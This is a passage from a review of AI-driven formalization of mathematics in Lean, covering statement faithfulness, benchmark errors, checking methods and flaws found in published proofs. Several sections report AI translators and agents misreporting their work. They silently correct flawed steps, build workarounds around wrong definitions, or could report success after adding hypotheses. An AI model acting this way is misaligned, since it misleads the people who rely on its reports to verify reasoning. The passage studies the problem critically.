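Reports from longer projects describe similar errors, whatever their cause. *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for research in economics and computation, reports that the most common problem in its formalizations was a mismatch between a statement and its source, such as a theorem that assumes a claim it should prove. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that inherited a wrong definition and built workarounds around it. In one case, the definition of a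 logical rule lacked a side condition that the textbook states only at the end of a long passage. A later proof kept failing, and the agent couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong.

*AI4SLT* (2026), which formalizes statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that the AI agent failed to catch in several rounds of its own review. The agent kept leaving `sorry` in the proofs and proposing larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking the statement when a `sorry` persists. This helps only with false statements, because a statement that is true but too weak can still be proved.

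### Errors in miniF2F

Provers' benchmark scores also depend on whether the Lean statements match the original problems. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked every problem in miniF2F and found discrepancies between the English and Lean versions of more than half. They corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems had been impossible to prove, for reasons as small as missing brackets. Many more were too easy because the Lean version left out part of the question, added a helpful assumption or covered only nonnegative numbers.

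The corrections lowered every prover's score. Goedel-Prover-V2 fell from 82.0% to 74.2% on the test problems. On the 45 test problems that had been simplified the most, it proved 36 instead of 42, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 10 instead of 21. Repairing the 13 unprovable problems in the test set had the opposite effect, because Goedel-Prover-V2 could then solve 8 of them.

The effect was larger for a pipeline that starts from the English problem. On the original benchmark, the best combination of translator and prover solved 77.5% of the test problems if every accepted proof counted, but only 49.2% if proofs of heavily simplified versions did not.

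### How well the checks work

Programs can detect some defects without understanding the source. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and unguarded operations such as division by a number that may be zero. The programs gave 4,833 warnings on about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five benchmarks. For 398 of these warnings, they also produced a certificate that the problem was defective. Such programs can't detect a statement that is consistent and provable but expresses the wrong theorem.

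Mohammad and Sheikh compared several ways of detecting wrong translations. They took correct Lean statements and changed them by fixed rules, for example by dropping a hypothesis or swapping quantifiers. The table shows how many of the changed statements each method caught when it wrongly flagged about 3% of the correct ones.

| Method | Changed statements caught |
|---|---:|
| Check that the statement can be proved automatically | 41.2% |
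| Back-translation | 58.9% |
| Model judge | 63.3% |
| Test lemmas | 89.6% |

These numbers are preliminary. They come from a workshop paper that proposes the winning method, and its category counts add up to 2,132 statements, not the stated 2,183. Other studies provide better evidence on back-translation and judges.

In back-translation, one model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the source, and a second model compares the result with the original. In Ospanov and colleagues' study, a judge of this kind passed 97.5% of the miniF2F test translations by Herald, a specialized translator, while Lean experts passed 62.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Herald had 128 attempts per problem, and the judge apparently considered them all, while the experts graded only the first one that compiled. When Herald had a single attempt, the judge was stricter than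 the experts, passing 49.6% against their 55.3%.

Back-translation is weakest at catching changed definitions. If the model is given only `HasRate gap`, it will write that the optimization method has a certain rate, however `HasRate` is defined. *EconCSLib* uses back-translation more cautiously, by showing a person the paper's statement, the Lean statement and the back-translation together.

**Equivalence tests.** If a trusted formal version already exists, a prover can try to derive each version from the other. But any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, even the convergence bound for gradient descent and the Pythagorean theorem, because each can be proved without using the other. BEq, one such test, therefore requires each derivation to use the statement it starts from, and it limits the prover's search.

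The limit makes the test miss many true equivalences. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) applied BEq to 183 pairs of statements that had both passed their other checks. It certified 61.7% of all the pairs as equivalent, and 48.9% of those that expressed the theorem in different Lean terms. A failure is therefore weak evidence that two statements differ. The test also needs a trusted version to compare with, which a new paper normally lacks. Feng and colleagues built a checker that also handles definitions, but they describe it as conservative too.

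Another approach is to prove **test lemmas**, which are consequences that the source theorem should have. For gradient descent on $f(x)=x^2$ with $L=2$ and $x_0=1$, the bound after ten steps should be 0.1. The version with a separate constant for each $k$ doesn't imply this bound, and a vacuous theorem fails the test because its hypotheses can't be verified. But $x^2$ is strongly convex, so the test would miss an added assumption of strong convexity. To catch added assumptions, the examples need to barely satisfy the source theorem's hypotheses.

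Mohammad and Sheikh automate this by having a model write the test lemmas and giving Lean 30 seconds for each derivation. The problem with equivalence applies here too, because they define a faithful translation as one that is provably equivalent to the intended statement. By that definition, the extreme value theorem with swapped quantifiers is faithful, since Lean can prove both versions. The method also depends on the time limit and on well-chosen lemmas, so its theoretical guarantees are weaker in practice than they seem.

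**Model judges.** Zhang and colleagues accept a statement only if it compiles and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both give it at least 9 out of 10. On 59 translations by Aristotle, this rule matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers in 54 cases (91.5%). LeanScorer, an earlier judge, matched it in 45 (76.3%). The reviewers found 44 of the rule's 46 accepted statements faithful. Most of the rule's errors were rejections of faithful translations.

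Code that compiles can still be wrong. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 198 of 227 university-level statements, but judges applying the same rule rejected 67 of the 198. Human reviewers confirmed real errors in 54 of those 67, or 27% of everything that compiled.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes. A review of 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that the judge had rejected found only four real errors, though Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewers, which may have made the count a little low. Even so, a judge that was useful for weak translators mostly raises false alarms on strong ones, unless it improves as well.

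Judges are less accurate on harder mathematics. In Patel and colleagues' tests, CriticLean, a judge trained for this task, was right on 86.4% of an easier benchmark but only 75% of graduate-level theorem statements. Judges can also miss subtle changes of meaning. In an example from Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and their judge missed the error. ProofLoom's Judge could make the same kind of mistake.

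Human reviewers also disagree about whether a translation is faithful. In Zhang and colleagues' study, any two of the three reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases, depending on the pair. One dispute was about whether a translation counts as stating a property that Lean's type for the object already guarantees.

Experts can also flag a correct statement as defective. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear-algebra exercise as a defect because its Lean version omits an assumption they call essential, that a space is finite-dimensional. The exercise is to prove that some subspace meets the kernel of a linear map only at zero and has the same image as the whole space. Any complement of the kernel has both properties, and the axiom of choice, which is available in Lean, guarantees that a complement exists even in infinite dimensions. Omitting the assumption therefore makes the theorem more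 general but not false.

More often, reviewers miss real errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that people formalized by hand and then reviewed. Three rounds of AI audits, two by Claude Fable 5 and one by GPT-5.6 Sol, found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. The audits also found that another seven theorems were false as published, mostly because they left out a trivial assumption. FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 corrections for mistranslations by October 2026.

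Wang and colleagues report that the expert who checked the 838 statements from M2F's two textbooks had nothing to correct, which is a little surprising given those numbers. Textbook statements are easier to translate than results from the *Annals*, but a second audit by a different model would take little effort and might well find errors.

Reading Lean statements is much easier than writing proofs, and people can practice it. Liehr and colleagues trained their group with a game in which a model produced two Lean versions of a theorem, one correct and one with a subtle error, and players had to find the error. The bigger problem is the number of statements to read. Feng and colleagues spent about six person-months on expert review and correction for one textbook, and rewrote roughly 30% of its major definitions and core theorems.

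The *Annals* project suggests a practical division of labor for checking a single paper. A person reads the main theorem and every definition it depends on, models then search the same code for errors, and the person decides which of the models' objections are right. The project's team fixed everything found this way, and nobody had reported another mistranslation by the time the paper appeared.

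## Formal proof as a test of written reasoning

When a formal statement is faithful and Lean accepts its proof, the theorem is true. But the source also contains a written argument, which Lean does not check. A system that formalizes a paper may follow this argument line by line, borrow its main idea or ignore it. How much the formalization reveals about the written argument depends on how closely the system followed it.

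### Four possible outcomes

Take a theorem with a faithful formal statement and a written proof that may or may not be sound.

| | Formalization completed | Formalization not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written proof sound | Both proofs are right, though they may differ | False alarm, because the system or the library fell short |
| Written proof flawed | Missed error, because the system repaired or replaced the argument | The failure may lead someone to the flaw |

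A false theorem has no complete formalization, so a missed error always concerns a flawed proof of a true theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that $x^3-x^2-x+1\ge0$ for $x\ge-1$. The flawed proof factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and claims that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, since at $x=0$ the polynomial is 1 and the product is $-1$. The second claim is wrong too, because $x-1$ is negative for every $x<1$. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a correct proof based on the right factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Such a proof is short:

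```lean
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ x + 1 := by linarith
  nlinarith [mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) h]
```

A translation that kept the author's step would have needed this line, which Lean rejects:

```lean
  have factored : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1) ^ 2 := by ring
```

So the test can catch a bad step only if the system has to state and prove that step.

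The strength of a completed formalization as evidence that a written proof is sound depends on how often the system succeeds with sound and with flawed proofs of true theorems. Suppose one written proof in five is flawed. If the system completes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones, a completed formalization lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 2.7%. If it completes 90% of both, the chance stays at 20%.

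A strong prover that is free to prove a theorem any way it can is probably closer to the second case. Removing the textbook's written proof hardly changed the results on AutoformBench, so a flawed proof probably wouldn't change them much either.

False alarms are also common. The gap between models' written and formal scores on CAM-Bench suggests that many sound arguments never become Lean proofs. Most of the obstructions in ProofLoom's ablation test came from an unsuitable Lean model rather than a false claim or missing assumption, though Wang and colleagues selected those cases. Still, a stuck formalization is weak evidence against a written proof until someone finds out why it is stuck.

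### Errors in a textbook and eight papers

When a Lean goal stays blocked, ProofLoom's Audit agent looks for the reason by tracing the goal back to its source passage and checking whether the passage supports the step. Wang and colleagues found 28 discrepancies this way, 15 in Lan's textbook and 13 in research papers, affecting 22 of the 33 developments. They did not count missing library lemmas, routine conditions such as nonzero denominators, or passages that are wrong only under one reading.

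In three cases, the relevant passages had already been revised by their authors. Two of these cases are in the first version of a preprint co-written by Kun Yuan, the corresponding author of the ProofLoom paper.

Most of the 28 don't show that a final theorem is false. Nine are invalid proof steps, such as a lost factor of ½, and others are misprinted formulas or proofs about a slightly different algorithm. For example, the optimizer MARS clips a vector to length 1 before updating its momentum, but the proof is about the update without clipping. If the old momentum is 0, the new vector is 2, and both have weight ½, the updated momentum is ½ in the algorithm but 1 in the proof.

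A few published results are false as printed. The main theorem about PAGE, a stochastic gradient method, allows any step size up to a maximum, but the number of steps it gives is sufficient only at that maximum. Wang and colleagues take $f(x)=x^2/2$, start at 1 and use a step size of 0.001, when the maximum is 1. The theorem guarantees an expected gradient of at most 0.1 after 100 steps, but the gradient is still above 0.9. Using the actual step size in the formula for the number of steps corrects the theorem.

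In another case, repairing the proof strengthened the theorem. One of Lan's methods produces $S$ candidate solutions, estimates the gradient at each from fresh samples and picks the one with the smallest estimate. The written proof wrongly applies an error bound that is valid for a candidate fixed in advance, because picking the smallest estimate favors candidates whose gradient the samples underestimated. Bounding the largest error among all the candidates avoids the problem. This proves the original theorem and improves its bound on the failure probability from $2^{-S}+(S+1)/\lambda$ to $2^{-S}+S/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a parameter of the theorem.

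### Two noise scales in Sharpness-Aware Minimization

The paper that introduced Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) proves a bound on the loss for new data. The theorem assumes that adding Gaussian noise of scale $\rho$ to the parameters doesn't lower the average loss. The proof needs the noise to stay mostly within distance $\rho$, so it switches to a smaller scale,

$$\sigma=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt k\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{\log(n)/k}\bigr)},$$

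where $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of training examples. It then uses the assumption at scale $\sigma$, although the theorem makes it only at scale $\rho$.

Wang and colleagues show that the assumption can hold at one scale and fail at the other. Their example has a single parameter, with value 0, and the loss

$$\ell(x)=0.5-0.2\cos x+0.1\cos 2x.$$

With $n=16$ and $\rho=2$, the formula gives $\sigma\approx0.75$. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, the average of $\cos x$ is $e^{-s^2/2}$ and the average of $\cos 2x$ is $e^{-2s^2}$. The average loss is therefore $0.5-0.2e^{-s^2/2}+0.1e^{-2s^2}$.

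| Noise | Average loss |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.400 |
| Scale used in the proof, $\sigma\approx0.75$ | 0.382 |
| Scale in the assumption, $\rho=2$ | 0.473 |

The point 0 is a low hump between two dips at about $\pm1.05$, where the loss is 0.35. Narrow noise often lands in the dips, but wide noise also reaches the hills around $\pm\pi$, where the loss is 0.8. So the theorem's assumption holds for this loss, but the step in the proof fails. This failure doesn't refute the theorem's conclusion, which could have another proof, and it isn't a criticism of the training method. Making the assumption at scale $\sigma$ repairs the step.

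The assumption at scale $\sigma$ appeared as an extra hypothesis in the Lean theorem, and ProofLoom's Judge flagged it. Without this check, the system could easily have kept the hypothesis, finished the proof and reported success.

### A gradient step that leaves the feasible set

The error in Lan's textbook with the widest effect is in Lemma 5.8, because the analyses of four algorithms depend on it. They need this inequality for a convex, $L$-smooth function $f$ and points $x,y$ in a feasible set $X$:

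$$\frac{1}{2L}\|\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y)\|^2\le f(x)-f(y)-\langle\nabla f(y),x-y\rangle.$$

The usual proof studies the height of $f$ above its tangent at $y$,

$$\varphi(z)=f(z)-f(y)-\langle\nabla f(y),z-y\rangle,$$

which is never negative. By the descent lemma, a gradient step from $x$ to $x-\frac1L\nabla\varphi(x)$ lowers $\varphi$ by at least $\frac1{2L}\|\nabla\varphi(x)\|^2$. Since $\varphi$ is still nonnegative after the step, it must have been at least that large before, and this is the inequality.

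The argument works if $f$ is convex and smooth on the whole space. Lan assumes smoothness only on $X$, and the step may leave $X$. This can't happen in one dimension, because the step never goes past $y$, but in two dimensions the step can move off the line through $x$ and $y$. For example, let $f(x)=\frac12(x_1+x_2)^2$, for which $L=2$, with $y=(0,0)$ and $x=(2,0)$. The step leads to $(1,-1)$, which lies outside $X$ if $X$ is the rectangle $-1\le x_1\le3$, $-0.05\le x_2\le1$. This $f$ is smooth everywhere, so the argument still works for it, but a function that is smooth only on the rectangle might behave in any way at $(1,-1)$.

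The inequality itself can also fail. Wang and colleagues cite a function, published by Yoel Drori in 2020, for which the left side is about 0.762 and the right side about 0.737 on the same rectangle and at the same two points. Lan's published errata revise the proof of the lemma, but the new proof still needs smoothness outside $X$.

ProofLoom repaired the analyses by adding assumptions, so its theorems are narrower than those in the book. For three of the algorithms, it assumes that each function extends to a convex function on the whole space that is smooth with the same constant. For the fourth, it assumes instead that the gradients on the interior of $X$ form a convex set.

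Nobody knows how many errors ProofLoom missed in the same sources. To measure that, someone would have to plant errors in sound proofs and count how many the system finds.

### The written and formal proofs of Navier–Stokes blow-up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that smooth solutions to these equations can break down, which resolves one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) links to a paper and a Lean formalization. OpenAI says that finding the proof took about 88 hours and that formalizing and verifying it took another 17 (quoted in Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026).

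The description of OpenAI's code repository *NavierStokesAndEuler* lists two theorems. The first is that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy exists for all time. The second is a similar result for periodic flows.

Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found two places where they differ. One is an estimate for the inverse of the operator

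$$N=(\sqrt2-1)\,\partial_1+\partial_2,$$

which acts on periodic functions of two variables. The paper bounds $m$ derivatives of $N^{-1}F$ using $m+4$ derivatives of $F$. The closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$.

The difference comes from an infinite sum. Applied to a wave with integer frequencies $k=(k_1,k_2)$, $N^{-1}$ divides by $(\sqrt2-1)k_1+k_2$, up to a constant. This number can be small. For $k=(12,-5)$ it is about $-0.029$, so the wave grows by a factor of 34. In general, the factor is at most proportional to $|k|$. Taking $m$ derivatives of the result multiplies this by up to $|k|^m$, while $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ make its coefficients shrink at least as fast as $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. The product is at most of order $|k|^{-3}$, and its sum over all pairs of integers converges because 3 is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses a library lemma with $|k|^{-4}$, so it needs one more derivative.

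By this calculation, the paper's estimate is right and the Lean version is a weaker estimate. The Lean theorem is about infinitely differentiable functions, so the extra derivative would matter only if a later step depended on the exact count, and no later step in the formal proof does.

The other, larger difference is in the proof that two solutions with the same data coincide. The paper bounds a pressure term inside a large ball in terms of the local size of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on the gradient of that difference. The paper cites a theorem about the Riesz transform, an operator that connects pressure to velocity, in the function space $L^{3/2}$. The Lean proof uses only the corresponding fact in $L^2$, which is much easier to prove, and then a Sobolev inequality, which brings in the gradient. A formalizer has an obvious reason to prefer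 this route because it avoids building the harder theory. But it leaves the paper's bound unchecked, and Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

Neither discrepancy affects the truth of the formally proved theorem, because Lean checked every lemma the formal proof uses. Bastounis and colleagues accept this and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they conclude that it needs the same peer review as any other proof. That seems right, particularly if someone wants to reuse one of the paper's lemmas.

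Their abstract suggests that formalization may offer no confidence in the original argument, but two mismatched lemmas don't establish this for the whole paper. Lean has confirmed any other lemma that matches its Lean version, and only comparing them all would show how many match.

They also apply a strict standard. In one of their examples, a written proof that $\operatorname{tr}(A^2)\ge0$ for a symmetric matrix $A$ first diagonalizes the matrix, while the Lean proof directly uses $\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2$. They call this a completely different proof, but many readers would say that the Lean version drops an unnecessary step.

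Comparing a paper with its formalization may also be getting faster. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two Navier–Stokes discrepancies in a little over three minutes. The prompts named the passage and suggested that something was wrong with it, so this doesn't show that the model would find such discrepancies by itself. Bastounis and colleagues still describe checking the examples by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

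### A hardness theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical text. Imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials with integer coefficients. The author picks the polynomial $p_e$ and defines $n_e$ as the least $n$ for which

$$p_e(n,x_1,\dots,x_k)=0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1,\dots,x_k$. The author then sets $r=1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2=r^2+2r+1$. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if $n_e$ exists. If the equation has a solution for every $n$, there is no such number, and a faithful translator should decline to translate.

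The theorem is that for $k\ge9$, no algorithm can decide for every $e$ whether $n_e$ exists, even with a halting-problem oracle, which reveals whether any given program eventually stops on a given input.

The proof uses a known theorem that matches every program with a polynomial for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program halts on input $n$. So $n_e$ exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. One could use the oracle to test the inputs one at a time, but the search never ends if the program halts on all of them. Standard results in computability theory show that no other method works either. Bastounis and colleagues add more alternating quantifiers to the definition of $n_e$ to get problems that remain undecidable even with much stronger oracles.

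A careless translator can avoid the question by using one of Lean's default values. For the polynomial $x_1+x_2-n$, every $n$ has the solution $(n,0)$, so $n_e$ doesn't exist. But Lean's `sInf`, which returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, gives 0 for the empty set. Then $r=1$, and Lean accepts the identity.

The theorem is about the worst case, and it has little bearing on ordinary formalization. It rules out a translator that gives the right verdict for every $e$ and never leaves a question open. In practice, an author who defines $n_e$ is supposed to prove that it exists. If the text contains that proof, the translator can formalize it, and if it doesn't, the translator can leave the existence claim as something to prove:

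```lean
theorem identity (B : ℕ → Prop) [DecidablePred B] (h : ∃ n, B n) :
    let r : ℚ := 1 / ((Nat.find h : ℚ) + 1)
    (r + 1) ^ 2 = r ^ 2 + 2 * r + 1 := by
  intro r
  ring
```

Here `B n` means that the equation has no solution for that `n`, and `Nat.find h` is the least such `n`. Unlike `sInf`, `Nat.find` requires a proof `h` that such an `n` exists. One can write this version without deciding whether $n_e$ exists, but anyone who applies it to a particular polynomial must supply `h`. A careful human referee would ask the author for the same proof. People have no general method for deciding whether $n_e$ exists either.

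The practical failures in the paper also have more ordinary causes. The Navier–Stokes mismatches came from choosing easier estimates. Bastounis and colleagues also discuss a project in which Meta reported translating 26 textbooks into Lean. The project reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but a critic on a Lean forum examined that book and couldn't find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to a guess-and-check procedure that, in their view, is bound to mistranslate because of the theorem. But they don't trace any of the errors to an undecidable definition, and ordinary translation mistakes seem a more likely explanation.

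### Checking reasoning one step at a time

A system that formalizes each step of a written proof separately has less room to substitute a different argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) takes this approach to proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, dividing each one into segments instead of searching for any proof of the whole theorem. Following the text this closely can show where the written proof has a gap.

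Euclid's first proposition has a famous gap. It constructs an equilateral triangle using a point where two circles cross, but Euclid never proves that they cross. If points could have only rational coordinates, the circles for a base from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ would not cross, because the triangle's height, $\sqrt3/2$, is irrational. A prover free to choose its own method could find the third corner by algebra and never expose the gap.

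Translating single steps can still hide errors. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this with planted mistakes. They took 1,179 mathematics solutions that language models had written and people had marked as free of errors, and split them into 12,784 steps, each with premises and a conclusion. A language model then made a subtly invalid copy of each step. The system under test translated both versions into Lean statements, and a prover tried to prove or refute each one.

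If the prover refutes the translation of a valid step, the translator has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of an invalid step, the translator has corrected the error without reporting it, which Cornish and colleagues call *silent correction*. In one case, a step assumed $3^x=5$, and the invalid copy had 51 in place of the correct value, 45. The translator, Kimina, made $x$ a real number in the correct version but a natural number in the invalid one. No natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, so the invalid version became vacuously true and therefore provable.

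All four translators trained specifically for formalization often corrected errors silently. One of them, Goedel, refuted the fewest valid steps and had the highest rate of silent correction on the three hardest of the four datasets. The four general-purpose models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, corrected errors silently less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training on statements with correct Lean proofs teaches a translator to produce provable statements. This is plausible, but the general-purpose models are also much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

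The combined score in FaithformBench partly hides how often translators silently correct errors. It adds half the rate of introduced errors, half the rate of silent correction, and the full rate of failure to produce usable Lean. Goedel has the best combined score of the four trained translators because it seldom fails to produce usable code. Anyone trying to catch mistakes in a model's reasoning should look at the silent correction rate separately.

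The benchmark gives only a lower bound on unfaithful translation, because a case doesn't count against the translator if the prover can't settle the statement. A translator could also get a perfect score by writing `0 = 0` for every valid step and `0 = 1` for every invalid one. The planted errors seem reliable, since three model judges considered 97.8% of the copies invalid on average, and people agreed with one of the judges on about 96% of a sample.

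In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe a system that translates undergraduates' proofs into Lean and gives feedback on each step. They warn that if the system silently repaired a flawed argument, students could no longer tell whether it had checked their own reasoning. LeanSide translates its Lean version of each step back into ordinary language and displays it next to the proof so that students can compare the two. Researchers could use a similar display for their papers, although they would have many more steps to read.

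### What mathematicians want from formalization

For some mathematicians, the main purpose of formalization is to check a doubtful proof. *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026) gives two examples. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture relied on computer calculations that referees found hard to verify, and a large team later formalized it. In December 2020 Peter Scholze proposed the Liquid Tensor Experiment to check one of his own proofs, and a group led by Johan Commelin finished it in July 2022. In projects like these, the people formalizing the proof work closely with the argument and notice when it fails.

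Lee also values formalization because it makes a theorem easier to revise later. One project formalized a bound of $2K^{12}$ on the number of pieces needed to cover certain sets. When someone found that changing a constant in the proof from $\frac19$ to $\frac18$ lowered the exponent to 11, the formal proof was fairly easy to update. Lean identifies the steps that no longer work after such a change, so nobody has to recheck the whole paper.

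Lee also sees benefits in changing the argument. Lee's team, while formalizing Maryna Viazovska's proof about sphere packing, found one part too technical and proved the same claim more directly. Bastounis and colleagues would count this as unfaithful. The new argument is an improvement if the goal is to establish the theorem or understand it better, but someone still has to read the replaced part to check the original paper. Lee's team can tell readers which part it changed, whereas an AI system may not report that it changed anything.

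In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman calls relying on Lean an appeal to authority and explains why a correct certificate can still be unsatisfying. Friedman draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean automates the skeptic's role, but people also learn mathematics by playing that role. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times soon sees why it can't, and a certificate doesn't provide that experience. This matters more when the formal and written proofs differ, because a reader who studies the paper and trusts Lean for the details may be relying on a check of different details.

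Bastounis and colleagues quote two public declarations from 2026. The Leiden Declaration warns that formalizations can mislead because translating between code and human mathematics is difficult. In the other, twenty-five Fields medalists wrote that solving problems is only a means to "conceptual understanding and insight". Bastounis and colleagues apply these concerns to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when they wrote in October. They expected an incomprehensible Lean proof to be worth less than one people could learn from, and considered it even worse if a mistranslated Lean proof led mathematicians to accept an incorrect written proof.
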